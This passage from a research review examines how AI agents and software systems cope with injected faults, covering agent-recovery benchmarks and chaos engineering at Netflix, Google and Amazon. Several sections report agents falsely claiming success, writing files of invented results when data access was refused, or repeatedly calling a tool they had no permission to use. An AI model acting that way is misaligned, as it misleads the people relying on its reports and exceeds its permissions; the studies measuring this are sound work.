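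In the tests by Huang and colleagues, performance fell by an average of 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in linear ones. The hierarchical team tested by Zhou and colleagues did almost as badly as their sequential one, but the two studies use the labels differently. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchical teams, a judge or critic could compare several agents' versions of the answer, while the supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' team had only one source of evidence. In both studies, the teams that held up best were those where the final decision could draw on a second version of the information.

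Huang and colleagues based their ranking on only two teams of each type. In the linear and flat groups, one of the two teams attempted only programming, the task that suffered most from errors, so the differences between types may partly reflect the particular teams.

Obvious mistakes again did less harm than subtle ones. Teams coped better with syntax errors than with code that ran but did the wrong thing. In three teams, raising the share of faulty lines in a message from 40% to 60% even improved the results, because other agents then noticed the errors and asked for corrections.

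Huang and colleagues tried two remedies: telling every agent to challenge the others' work and adding an inspector to correct their messages. In one linear team, a faulty agent reduced success on programming problems from 76.2% to 43.3%. Using both remedies raised success under the same fault to 75.0%.

### How far the results apply to the strongest models

Most of the detailed results come from small, cheap or older models. For example, Kaynar and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge answers but did not test it as an agent.

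| Study | Models tested as agents |
|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o |
| AgentChaos | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Seed-1.8 |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4 |
| Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B |
| Dip and colleagues | Seven open models; GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna |
| *AgentFaultBench* | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1; later a Claude model and GPT-6.1 Sol |

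Newer models seem to handle many explicit errors well. In later experiments with *AgentFaultBench*, the Sol and Claude agents completed every recoverable case with a known outcome, even without extra advice. These experiments used only three familiar tasks, and the prompt supplied the exact text to write, so they tested persistence and care more than judgment.

Agents handle hidden problems worse. *OrchestraBench* (2026) gave a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent a chain of calculations and used prompts to simulate several kinds of failure. When a tool failed, the agent always recovered by doing the arithmetic itself, but an agent booking travel could not replace a missing flight list that way. The Claude agent never recovered when misleading material had entered its context or when it had acted too early. Two other models showed the same pattern.

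Dip and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of GPT-5.6 and open models. When a reply contained a wrong count and no hint of the fault, the three GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers in 70.2% of runs, almost as often as the open models (74.0%). The lack of any hint makes this test unusually hard, but the researchers found the same kind of fault in real databases.

Greater ability may also bring new problems. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested five OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, and found that these messages did the most harm to the strongest models. An error message may tell the reader to run a command or change a setting, and an agent can go wrong by following incorrect advice.

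Failure rates measured on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 are therefore a poor guide to how today's best models handle a timeout. The weakness to silent faults is more likely to persist in the newest models, though the evidence comes from a few narrow tests.

### When an injected error improved the result

In some settings, the agent teams that Huang and colleagues tested did better with injected errors than without them. The largest gain was 12.1%, for a team of debating agents using GPT-3.5 to compare texts. In a programming task, the researchers inserted a mistake into one agent's code, next to an existing one. A second agent noticed the new mistake and asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed both.

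The second agent could have requested another review without the injected mistake, so the system did not need the shock to get this apparent benefit. The experiment also left the model and the team's instructions unchanged, so the benefit ended with the task and the next one began with the same weaknesses.

The other fault tests also reveal weaknesses without repairing them. The Monitor and the second copy of the evidence reduced failures, but researchers had to design and add them.

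## Whether AI systems recover better after repair or training on faults

Researchers test whether an agent can learn to recover better by changing it and injecting the faults again. They can train the model on tasks that contain faults, or change only the program around it, for example by adding instructions about backup tools. Both approaches have improved recovery in controlled tests, and written instructions have usually helped more than training. There is much less evidence that an agent exposed to faults keeps getting stronger, or that it copes better with new kinds of fault.

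### Retrying, switching and giving up

When the travel agent's flight search fails, the right response depends on how long the fault will last and whether another service still works. Random fault injection sets both at random, so the results make an agent that retries blindly look good whenever the fault happens to clear and a sensible agent look bad when it doesn't.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, dealt with this by assigning each task to one of three scenarios:

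- Retry: the original tool stays available, so a repeated call can work.
- Switch: the injector blocks one tool for the whole task, but another tool can provide the same information.
- No way out: the injector blocks every route, so the agent should stop and hand the customer over to a person.

Any call to an unblocked tool also had a 40% chance of a random fault, with at most five random faults per task. Six of the nine fault types produced an error message. The other three were silent: missing data, outdated values, and numbers wrong by 10–25%.

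The researchers first tested seven models as they were, on ten sets of tasks in customer service and function calling (producing correct requests to software tools). Success fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The exception was a 6-point rise on a set of only 50 tasks. Chance could explain that rise and several of the smallest falls.

Models that scored high without faults could still do much worse with them. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, fell from 91.2% to 71.1% on telecom tasks. Larger models sometimes lost less, but Qwen3-235B, the largest of the four Qwen models, lost 15.8 points on one set of retail tasks and 33.5 points on function calling.

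### What training and a recovery memory achieved

Chen and colleagues then tried to improve the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters. They trained it on 937 retail tasks and kept another 402 for testing. During reinforcement learning, the model attempted each task eight times without faults and eight times with them. A completed task earned up to 1 point, with deductions for taking too long. A failed task earned at most 0.3, depending on how many of the required steps the model had completed. An attempt that made the same call four times earned nothing. Training began with the retry scenario and added the other two later.

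Exposure to faults alone was not enough, because the untrained model seldom recovered, which left few good attempts to reinforce. The researchers therefore added a "Bayesian Tool Memory" to the prompt during training. This text contains a map of which tools can replace which, rules such as "retry at least once before switching", and estimates of how often tasks succeed after a particular fault in a particular tool.

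Each estimate is α/(α + β), where α is the number of tasks that succeeded after the fault and β is the number that failed. Suppose the memory starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and the flight search then times out in ten tasks, seven of which still succeed. The estimate becomes (1 + 7)/(2 + 10), or 67%. Some of the seven may have succeeded without a retry, so this isn't the chance that a retry will work.

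The memory can stay in the prompt after training, and it also works with an untrained model, so the researchers could test the two separately. These are the success rates on the 402 test tasks:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | No faults | Faults, original tools | Faults, five extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Trained, no memory | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Memory, no training | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
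| Trained, with memory | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

Training and the memory both helped, and neither measurably harmed performance when there were no faults. With the original tools, faults lowered the unchanged model's score by 44.2 points. Training recovered about 14% of that loss, the memory 38%, and the two together 47%.

Even the unchanged model did much better when it had five extra tools that gave it other ways to find the same information. The comparison is rough because the blocked tools weren't identical in the two conditions, but a second way to look up an order may help more than training.

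Most of the memory's benefit came from instructions the researchers wrote. In a separate comparison on all 1,339 tasks, including those used for training, the map and rules alone raised success under faults from 23.2% to 33.7%, while the estimates alone raised it to 24.9%.

The benefit also varied with the type of fault:

| Fault | Unchanged | With memory | With memory and training |
|---|---|---|---|
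| Server error | 6.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% |
| Timeout | 12.4% | 32.5% | 38.1% |
| Changed data format | 14.9% | 27.5% | 40.0% |
| Outdated values | 28.9% | 31.6% | 37.0% |
| Slightly wrong values | 33.8% | 29.2% | 39.8% |

The memory was most useful when a clear error prompted the model to consult it. It helped little with outdated values, and success with slightly wrong values fell by 4.6 points. Training appears to have helped more there, adding 10.5 points. But one task could contain several faults, so some of that gain may come from better handling of the other faults.

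A 40% fault rate is deliberately harsh. When only 5% of calls could go wrong, the unchanged model succeeded on 53.2% of tasks, and the version with memory and training succeeded on 62.2%, close to its score without faults. Memory and training together therefore removed most of the damage from faults at the 5% rate, but only about half at the 40% rate.

With both measures, Qwen3-8B rose from 33.3% to 41.4% under faults, a gain of 8.1 points compared with 20.7 for the smaller Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-8B did not write out its reasoning before acting, so its size may not explain the smaller gain. Still, a model that already copes better with faults may not gain as much as Qwen3-4B did.

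The study has other limits. Each model was trained only once, so a second run might have given different results. The model with both measures used 67% more tokens under faults than the unchanged one. The test also left out the no-way-out scenario, because the existing tasks give no credit for stopping. Training gave no credit for it either, so an agent that correctly told a customer that nothing could be done earned no more than one that failed another way. The results therefore do not show that the model learned when to give up.

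### How far the training carried over to other tasks

A model that learned to recover from faults in retail tasks would be more useful if it could also recover in other areas, such as airline booking. Chen and colleagues tested the retail-trained model on three other sets of tasks, with and without a memory written for each new area. All figures are success rates under faults.

| Tasks | Unchanged | Retail training | New memory | Both |
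|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (584 tasks) | 30.7% | 33.4% | 36.6% | 39.7% |
| Function calling (200) | 13.5% | 15.0% | 16.5% | 18.5% |
| Telecom (114) | 19.3% | 20.2% | 21.1% | 21.9% |

Training alone added 2.7 points on airline tasks. If the two versions of the model had attempted separate sets of 584 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.307 × 0.693/584 + 0.334 × 0.666/584) ≈ 0.027

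This is as large as the gain. Both versions attempted the same tasks, which may make the comparison more precise, but the gain could still easily be due to chance. The 1.5-point gain on function calling is three tasks out of 200, and the gain on telecom tasks is a single task. All three differences are gains, so some of the training may have carried over, but not much.

A memory written for the new area helped more in all three cases, but someone has to write it. The map for a shop lists ways to find an order, which don't help an agent looking for a flight.

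### Why PALADIN's larger gains are weaker evidence

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) report much larger improvements. They fine-tuned four open models on more than 50,000 recorded tasks, about 80% of which contained a failure followed by a recovery. Unlike inoculation prompting, which limits what a model learns from bad examples, this training relies on good examples of agents responding to errors. When the trained agent encounters an error, it also finds the closest match in a bank of more than 55 example failures and takes the action listed there. For example, it waits and tries again if a service is overloaded, but ends the task and reports the problem if the service rejects its password.

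Gemma-3-12B originally recovered from 23.75% of failures. After training, it recovered from 61.4% without the example bank and 89.68% with it (the abstract also gives 89.86%). Vuddanti and colleagues call the gain from 23.75% to 89.68% a 66% relative improvement, but it is a gain of 66 percentage points, or a relative increase of 278%.

The main weakness is that GPT-5 was used at every stage. It wrote the recoveries in the training data. During the test, it simulated the tools, including their responses to the agent's attempts to recover. It also graded the results, using guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies. A model trained to imitate GPT-5's recoveries is likely to match a GPT-5 grader's criteria, and a simulated tool may accept a correction that a real one would reject. Chen and colleagues also simulated their faults, but used the benchmarks' own checks of whether the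 agent had completed the task.

The gain also looks larger because the comparison is with the original Gemma model, which had no special training in using these tools. A version trained only on successful tasks, with no recoveries, completed 57.4% of tasks, compared with 23.6% for the original model and 78.4% for PALADIN. Ordinary practice with the tools could therefore account for 34 of the 55 percentage points gained in task completion. It did much less for the recovery rate, which reached only 32.8%, so the recovery examples seem to have taught the model something further.

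In another of the study's comparisons, an agent that had access to suitable recovery instructions about 70% of the time recovered from 76.3% of failures. It did better than the PALADIN model without its example bank but worse than the full PALADIN system. This comparison fits what Chen and colleagues found about written instructions.

Perhaps the most useful result is that the PALADIN agent falsely claimed success after about 17% of failures, compared with 71% for the original Gemma agent. Kaynar and colleagues' Monitor reduced a similar problem without retraining the agent. However, PALADIN's figure again depends on GPT-5's grading, and an independent check of the tools' final state would be more convincing.

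### Changing how the model receives an error

Some repairs need neither training nor a new list of instructions for every tool. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, keeping the error the same but changing where it appeared in the conversation. Normally, an error appears only in the tool's reply. In the version they settled on, the program that runs the model leaves this reply in place and adds a user message after it that repeats the error and gives one sentence of advice, such as that the failure is temporary and the same call should work next time.

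On ToolMaze, a set of tasks with injected faults, the message raised the pass rate on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from temporary faults. For example, Qwen3-8B passed 3% of runs with such faults before the change and 43% after it. A pass under a permanent fault meant only that the model had stopped, not that it had finished the task.

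On the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the message made no measurable difference. Those tasks involve several rounds of conversation, and correcting a single step may not change the outcome. The program also included no advice about missing tools, one of the faults in that test.

The program's main difficulty was telling one kind of error from another. Working from the wording alone, it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong advice for 3.9%, and none for the rest. An alternative that received the exact type of every injected fault had a pass rate 17 to 19 points higher. It also presented its advice in a different form, so knowledge of the fault may not explain the whole difference. Even so, tool owners could probably help agents a good deal by labelling each error as temporary or permanent.

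An earlier version of the repair fixed one fault but made another worse. It deleted the failed call from the conversation and restated the error in the user's original message. This made most models better at recovering from temporary errors. But when an error was impossible to fix, Llama-3.3-70B stopped calling tools in only 2% of cases, compared with 95% before the change. When the failed call was left in place and the advice was put in a new message, the model stopped every time. A developer who tested the earlier version only with temporary faults would have released an agent that kept calling a tool it had no permission to use.

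Woo and colleagues also tried the final version with a coding agent that needed data from a service. When the service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a results file. Without the added message, it wrote a file of invented results in 33% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B. When the service failed only temporarily, adding the message raised the share of successful runs from 50% to 100% with Qwen3-32B, but the share fell from 50% to 33% with Qwen3-8B. With only six tasks per model, these percentages could change a good deal in a larger test.

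### Keeping a retry from booking a second room

Advising an agent to retry a failed call is safe only if the call had no effect. This was always true in Chen and colleagues' simulator, where a call that returned an error never took effect. With a real hotel, the confirmation may get lost after the booking has gone through, and a retry could then book a second room. Woo and colleagues therefore recommend limiting their retry advice to calls that are safe to repeat.

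An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. To make a hotel booking idempotent, the agent program can attach a unique key to the request. The hotel's system stores the key with the booking, and if a second request arrives with the same key, it returns the first booking instead of making another. This prevents a double booking only if the hotel's system checks the keys.

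Xu tested this protection by crashing an agent program just after its action took effect and by delivering the same request twice. Three simpler programs without the protection each repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases, while the full version never did.

However, the key does not show the agent whether the first booking went through. After a crash, Xu's full program checks whether the target system has a record of the action. Without this check, there were still no duplicates, but the outcome remained unknown in all 100 cases where the program had crashed after the action. In the hotel example, the customer would have one room, but the agent could not confirm the booking.

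When Xu removed the program's record of what it was about to do, along with the functions that depend on that record, the program recovered in 200 of 300 cases, compared with all 300 for the full version. Xu removed these parts together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

With these safeguards, the full program handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as finished unless it could save evidence of it, so when Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. That may be the right choice for a payment, but the repair gave the system a new way to get stuck. A simpler safeguard, which rejected any action without valid permission, blocked all 100 unauthorised actions with no measurable loss of speed.

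Xu's results are strong evidence about how this program behaves but weaker evidence about other systems. The 200 trials reused 24 constructed cases, so they amount to far fewer than 200 independent tests. Xu also built the target system, which honoured the keys correctly. The work is a single-author preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

### Training runs that survive hardware failures

Fault injection can also test the systems used to train a model. Training a large language model occupies many chips for a long time, and a single failure can halt the whole job. Engineers usually protect against this by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model from which training can restart. PyTorch's *torchft* software handles faults at every training step, so the rest of the job can continue when part of it fails.

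PyTorch's *Fault Tolerant Llama* describes a demonstration of recovery from frequent failures without checkpoints. The title gives 2,000 artificial failures, about one every 15 seconds, but the caption of the main chart gives 1,200, perhaps because the chart covers only part of the run. At that rate, 2,000 failures would take a little over eight hours and 1,200 would take five. The chart has small spikes where a worker was recovering, but according to the caption these affected the measurements and not the model.

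By either count, training continued through far more failures than an ordinary job would meet in the same time. AMD's *Resilient Large-Scale Training* describes how the company later used the same software to train without checkpoints on about a hundred graphics processors, though this is AMD's account of its own system.

Engineers designed the training software in these cases to survive the loss of a worker, and tests with injected failures confirmed that it could. The resulting language model is no better at handling a broken flight search than one trained on hardware that never failed.

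### Whether exposure to faults makes a system antifragile

People designed the repairs described so far for faults they had in mind. For an AI system to count as antifragile, the faults themselves would have to make it better. The most useful improvement would carry over to unfamiliar faults and keep growing as the system was exposed to more of them.

The evidence on unfamiliar faults is limited. Chen and colleagues tested their model on new tasks, but it had already encountered all nine fault types in training. Vuddanti and colleagues tested agents on errors missing from PALADIN's example bank and report that the agents coped well. But the recovery rates in their text, such as 79.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 94.7% for Qwen-2.5-14B, match the main results for all four models to a tenth of a percentage point. All four are unlikely to have done equally well on familiar and unfamiliar errors, so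 the text may just repeat the main results. The abstract instead reports that PALADIN kept 95.2% of its recovery performance with unfamiliar tools.

Older research on image recognition suggests that training on injected faults might do little to help AI systems handle real ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* found that robustness to artificial changes in images often carried over little, or not at all, to natural changes. Language models may generalise better, because an error message can explain what went wrong in words the model already understands. They lose this advantage when a fault is silent, because there is no message.

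The evidence on whether gains accumulate is somewhat better. Chen and colleagues tested a version of their agent's memory that revised its estimates after every task. These updates raised success under faults from 33.7% to 40.8% when the estimates started without any information, and from 37.8% to 41.6% when they started from training data. In both cases the agent improved through experience with faults, without anyone repairing it between tasks, which makes it antifragile in a limited sense.

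However, the benchmark gave the memory accurate feedback on whether each task had succeeded, whereas a travel company might not find out that a booking was wrong until the customer reached the hotel. The gain may also level off quickly, since the two versions finished within a point of each other even though one had started with far more data. The estimates cover only tools and faults already on the memory's list.

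*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) tested accumulation more directly. Kubernetes is software for running programs across many servers. The researchers injected faults into a Kubernetes system and let an AI agent diagnose and repair them. The agent kept a record of each incident, including what it did and whether that worked. When a new incident began, the program could find records of similar incidents and add them to the agent's prompt.

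The researchers compared this with runs in which the agent received no past records. They scored the agent from 0 to 1 on detecting the fault, identifying its cause, fixing it and avoiding further damage. They ran each condition 20 times per fault.

| Injected fault | With past incidents | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing entry in stored credentials | 0.863 | 0.805 | +0.058 |
| Processor limit too low | 0.682 | 0.592 | +0.091 |
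| Health check at the wrong address | 0.858 | 0.889 | −0.032 |
| All three | 0.801 | 0.762 | +0.039 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The overall gain of 3.9 points was not, so it could be due to chance. The processor result shows that 20 runs are too few to settle much. With 40 runs per condition, the apparent gain of 9.1 points became a loss of 3.1, which was not significant either.

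An earlier analysis of the same agent's ordinary work had suggested an improvement of 19%, based on comparing incidents for which the agent found relevant records with incidents for which it found none. The agent finds relevant records mainly for problems it has handled before, which are often the ones it handles well. The comparison therefore couldn't separate the benefit of the records from the ease of the incidents. A company could make the same mistake when it attributes better results to its agent's growing experience.

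In another 360 runs, Odmark and colleagues varied how many past incidents the agent could draw on. For missing credentials, the records helped by 9.4 points with only the five most similar incidents available and by 10.9 points with all of them available, so those five provided most of the benefit. Averaged over three faults, the effect rose from −1.0 to +3.9 points as more incidents became available, but none of these averages differed significantly from zero.

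The records seemed to do slight harm in the case of the processor limit. The search program picked out mostly incidents caused by too little memory, because they shared words such as "limit" and "container" with the processor fault. The agent then tended to copy their solution and raise the memory limit. Similarly, a travel agent whose records are full of brief outages that ended after a retry may keep retrying a service that has closed for good.

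The study tested one agent on one system, and the three faults in each experiment came from about 24 categories of cause. A larger and more varied collection of incidents might help more. But the results count against the idea that an agent grows steadily more resilient just by storing records of what has gone wrong. The records helped when they described the same mechanism as the new fault, and no such records exist for a fault that nobody has seen before.

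A better test, which none of these studies ran, would train copies of one model on one, three or nine types of fault, with the same total amount of practice. Each copy would then be tested on a type that none had been trained on. If the copy trained on the most types did best, that would mean exposure to varied faults builds a general skill.

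## What failure drills have done for organisations

Large internet companies have staged failures in conventional software for about twenty years, and most of the practice's reputation comes from Netflix, Google and Amazon. Engineers at Netflix and Google have described many weaknesses that drills exposed, some of which staff then repaired. It is much harder to show that drills reduced outages at any of these companies.

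### Netflix and the reboot of 2014

At the end of September 2014, AWS rebooted about a tenth of its cloud machines to fix a security flaw. Some of them ran Netflix's Cassandra databases. By Netflix's own account, quoted in InfoQ (2014), 218 of its more than 2,700 Cassandra servers rebooted, and 22 of those were on hardware that did not come back. Netflix's automation detected the failed servers and replaced them with little human help, and the company had no downtime that weekend.

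Computerworld credited Chaos Monkey, which Netflix had been using on its Cassandra database for about a year. But Netflix had also chosen a database that keeps working when nodes fail. If each piece of data has copies on three randomly chosen nodes, and 22 of 2,700 nodes fail, the chance that a given piece loses all three copies is (22/2,700)³, or about one in two million. Netflix's whole database team was also on alert, so people could have replaced 22 nodes by hand.

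The drills may have made the most difference to automatic replacement. A 2013 Netflix post, *Introducing Chaos to C\**, says the company could run Chaos Monkey on Cassandra because of the database's design, automatic repair, and monitoring that could distinguish a lost node from a brief network problem. A year of drills gave engineers many chances to find mistakes in the monitoring and repair programs. Wanting to run the drills may also have led Netflix to build those programs.

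Netflix survived this kind of failure that weekend, but we can't tell how it would have done without Chaos Monkey. A comparison with other AWS customers who used Cassandra but ran no drills would help. The effect of the drills is also hard to isolate in Netflix's longer record, because so much else changed at the same time. In 2012 its cloud architect, Adrian Cockcroft, told SiliconANGLE that the company had become much more reliable as it moved to the cloud.

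### What Netflix's automated experiments found

Chaos Monkey tests the loss of a server. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a later platform that tests what happens when one of Netflix's internal services slows down or returns errors. The platform automates the two-group comparison that Netflix's engineers had suggested for the bookmark service. It randomly chooses two groups of users, each 1% of the total in the paper's example, and sends each group to its own small copy of the service under study. It breaks a connection in only one of the copies.

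A second program chose many of the experiments, prioritising connections that carried many requests. These experiments revealed several incorrect time limits, and some services that mattered more to customers than their owners had intended.

In one experiment, the platform added about 900 milliseconds of delay to a call. Netflix's programs make such calls from a fixed pool of threads, ten by default, and each thread waits until it gets an answer or reaches its time limit. If an answer normally takes 50 milliseconds, ten threads can handle 200 calls a second. With the delay they can handle only about 11, and the program returns a default response for the rest. The time limit was much longer than the service normally needed, so the remedy was to shorten it. With a limit of 100 milliseconds, for example, the same ten threads could try 100 calls a second.

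Because the platform assigns users at random, these experiments are strong evidence of a fault's effects. They don't measure the effect of the testing programme itself, since the company serving both groups of users runs the tests. To learn whether the programme reduces outages, Netflix would need to compare services in the programme with services it left out.

Basiri and colleagues, who all worked on the team that built the platform, acknowledge its limits. In one experiment they made a service return errors, and Netflix coped. But the injected error did not imitate an incident Netflix also had, in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them.

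Few teams used the platform while it was voluntary. When the platform's own team began to generate experiments automatically, it had to check each apparent weakness by hand, which was slow and tedious. The team also found some mismatched time limits by displaying every service's settings on one screen, without injecting any fault. A company that wants to know how useful its drills are should therefore compare them with inspections that take less work, as well as with doing nothing.

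### Staged disasters at Google and Amazon

Google's reliability engineers started the company's disaster exercises in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. The exercises run for several days every year and cover the whole company, including departments such as finance and personnel. The organisers keep some experts and managers from taking part, to see whether everyone else can cope without them. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes what went wrong in some of the early exercises.

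In one exercise, the organisers simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in California and shut down a real data centre in the area. Some teams had planned to move their services to their desk computers, but the organisers had disconnected the headquarters too. The outage also broke the login systems and locked most teams out of those computers.

In a simulated power cut, a Google data centre had to run on its generators and buy a large amount of diesel without the people who normally approve spending. The company had a written procedure for emergency spending, but the data centre's staff did not know where to find it. They found an employee willing to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

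The best evidence of improvement concerns Google's emergency communications plan. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and Google discovered that the call could hold only 40. Staff had clearly got better at this task. An email with a link to the plan might have achieved the same, but without the first exercise nobody would have known that the email was needed.

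This improvement came in a drill, though, and Krishnan gives no figures for real outages. Krishnan is also an insider who, by 2015, had run the programme for about nine years, according to the conference page for *10 Years of Crashing Google*. Krishnan does acknowledge that each exercise takes up the time of hundreds of staff, and that some have caused accidental outages and lost revenue. Krishnan also notes that most of Google's operations teams were already testing their systems and training for emergencies before the exercises began, so it is harder to tell what the exercises added.

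Google lets a service skip a test that its owners already know it would fail. Netflix similarly avoided breaking connections it judged unsafe to break, such as those with no fallback. These exemptions spare customers pointless outages, but they also mean a company can have a high pass rate despite many known weaknesses. A company should count exempted services as failures until someone fixes them.

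The effect of Amazon's GameDay is even harder to judge. Staff had months of warning, so a count of the problems found on the day would miss those they had already fixed. Only a record of real outages over several years could show the full effect, and that record would also reflect everything else that changed as Amazon grew. In 2011, an AWS outage brought down Reddit, Quora and about 70 other sites, but neither that outage nor Netflix's quiet weekend is enough to show whether drills work.

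### Planned outages of a service that was too reliable

Google has taken Chubby, a very reliable lock service, offline to stop other teams depending on it. Programs use Chubby to agree on which of them is in charge of a task. Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that users build on the performance they actually get, whatever the provider promises. If real failures have not pushed Chubby's availability below its target in a quarter, its team takes it down on purpose.

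If the target is 99.9% uptime, a service can be down for about 130 minutes in a 90-day quarter. If real failures have used up 30 of those minutes, the team can deliberately cause about 100 more without breaking its promise to users.

This case fits the suppression argument best, because it is clear what builds up between failures, namely other teams' unsafe dependencies on Chubby. If teams add four a month and nothing exposes them, there will be 144 after three years, and a long outage could break them all at once. With an outage every quarter, no more than 12 accumulate, provided that each outage exposes them all and their owners fix them. Reading code might find the same dependencies, but a planned outage also gives their owners a pressing reason to remove them.

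Google distinguishes its planned Chubby outages from failure injection, which it says has a different purpose. The outages are mainly meant to correct what other teams expect of Chubby, and may not make Chubby itself any sturdier. Google could measure the benefit by comparing how many services break in unplanned Chubby outages before and after the planned ones began.

### Why error handling is worth testing

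Netflix's engineers supported chaos experiments by citing a finding that bad handling of non-fatal errors caused 92% of catastrophic failures. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014), the source of that figure, examined a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used data systems, including Cassandra. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access, and bad error handling caused 44 of them. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 97%.

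Many of the mistakes were simple:

| Cause of the catastrophic failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The program ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The program shut everything down in response to too broad a range of errors | 8% |
| The programmer had left a note to finish the error handling later | 2% |
| Another mistake that would have shown up as soon as the faulty code ran | 23% |
| A more complex mistake in error handling | 34% |
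| Something other than error handling | 8% |

One unfinished error handler brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines. Code like this rarely runs in normal service, which is a good argument for causing faults on purpose.

The study by Yuan and colleagues is a weaker argument for deliberately causing failures in a live system than in a test environment. It found that 98% of all the failures studied could be reproduced on three machines or fewer, and that 77% could be reproduced with a unit test, a small automatic check of one part of a program. The systems had already been through random error injection, which missed these failures. Most of the failures needed at least two events, usually in a particular order, which random injection seldom produces. The researchers suggest that it may work better to start from each piece of error-handling code and write a test that reaches it.

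They also wrote Aspirator, a program that scans code for the simplest mistakes. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems, and developers had fixed or confirmed 143 of these. The researchers estimate that it could have prevented more than 30% of the catastrophic failures without anyone deliberately causing a fault.

Inspecting an AI agent this way could reveal an empty error handler in the program around the model, but not a weakness in how the model itself responds to errors.

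In the same study, only 2 of the 40 sampled Cassandra failures were catastrophic, compared with 21 of 41 for HBase, a database that relies on a central master. These are shares of reported failures, not failure rates, but they support the view that Netflix's choice of Cassandra partly explains how well it came through the weekend in 2014.

### Selection, confounding and the missing control group

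Reviews of chaos engineering collect many more cases, but more success stories do not solve the problem of comparison. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2024) reviewed 96 academic and industry sources in *Chaos Engineering: A Multi-Vocal Literature Review*. They cite outage losses of $669 million at 38 cloud providers between 2007 and 2013, which explains why companies want fewer outages but is not evidence that drills reduce them. The review's stated questions covered how people define the practice, what problems it is meant to solve, which tools exist and how researchers evaluate them, but not whether companies had fewer outages after adopting it.

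*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 online sources written by practitioners, 32 of them from vendors' websites. Forming a hypothesis was mentioned in 47 sources, but only 20 discussed checking it against the result. The researchers then presented their findings to engineers at the chipmaker NXP, which tested whether the ideas made sense to practitioners, not whether they reduced outages.

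Fossati and colleagues also mention an analysis of historical data by Tucker and others, which identified cases where chaos engineering could benefit a business. Haley Tucker was on the Netflix team that built the automated platform. The analysis may well be right, but it needs independent confirmation, as does any survey paid for by a company that sells chaos-testing tools.

Even an honest survey could mislead, because companies choose whether to run failure drills. Suppose that drills have no effect, and that 100 companies with strong engineering teams have 4 outages a year each while 100 with weak teams have 12. If 60 of the strong companies and 10 of the weak ones run drills, the companies with drills will average about 5.1 outages a year and those without will average about 9.5.

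| | Strong companies | Weak companies | Average outages a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run drills | 60 | 10 | 5.1 |
| Do not run drills | 40 | 90 | 9.5 |

Companies that run failure drills have 46% fewer outages, entirely because of the kind of companies they are. A survey of a vendor's current customers would worsen this selection bias by leaving out companies that tried the product and gave up.

Comparing one company before and after it adopts drills avoids this problem but creates others. Companies often start drills after a bad year. A company that averages 6 independent outages a year will have 10 or more in about one year in twelve. If it starts drills after a year with 10, it should expect about 6 the next year even if the drills do nothing, and it may credit the drills with a 40% reduction. Companies that start drills also often improve their monitoring, hire more engineers or add backup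 servers at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the drills.

A large company could get a better answer by choosing at random which of its services start drills this year and which wait until next year. Suppose a typical service has one serious outage a year and drills would prevent 30% of them. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need

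n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.7) / 0.3² ≈ 148 services

observed for a year. A company with hundreds of services could manage this, but a small one could not. The result might also understate the benefit, because engineers would apply what they learned to services in the waiting group, and a repair to one service can protect others that depend on it.

### Learning from failed rocket launches

Rocket launches allow a more systematic study of whether organisations learn from failure, because each launch clearly succeeds or fails. Madsen and Desai (2010) studied the orbital launch industry in *Failing to Learn?* and found that organisations learned more effectively from failures than from successes, and that the knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly.

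The size of a failure affected how well organisations learned from it. If organisations learn more from larger failures, that is a problem for anyone hoping to learn from small, harmless ones. NASA's response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its seven crew members in 2003 would fit this pattern. Within months, according to strategy+business, a commission had reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews. A harmless fault in a test seldom gets that much attention, and people who get through a near miss may even become complacent.

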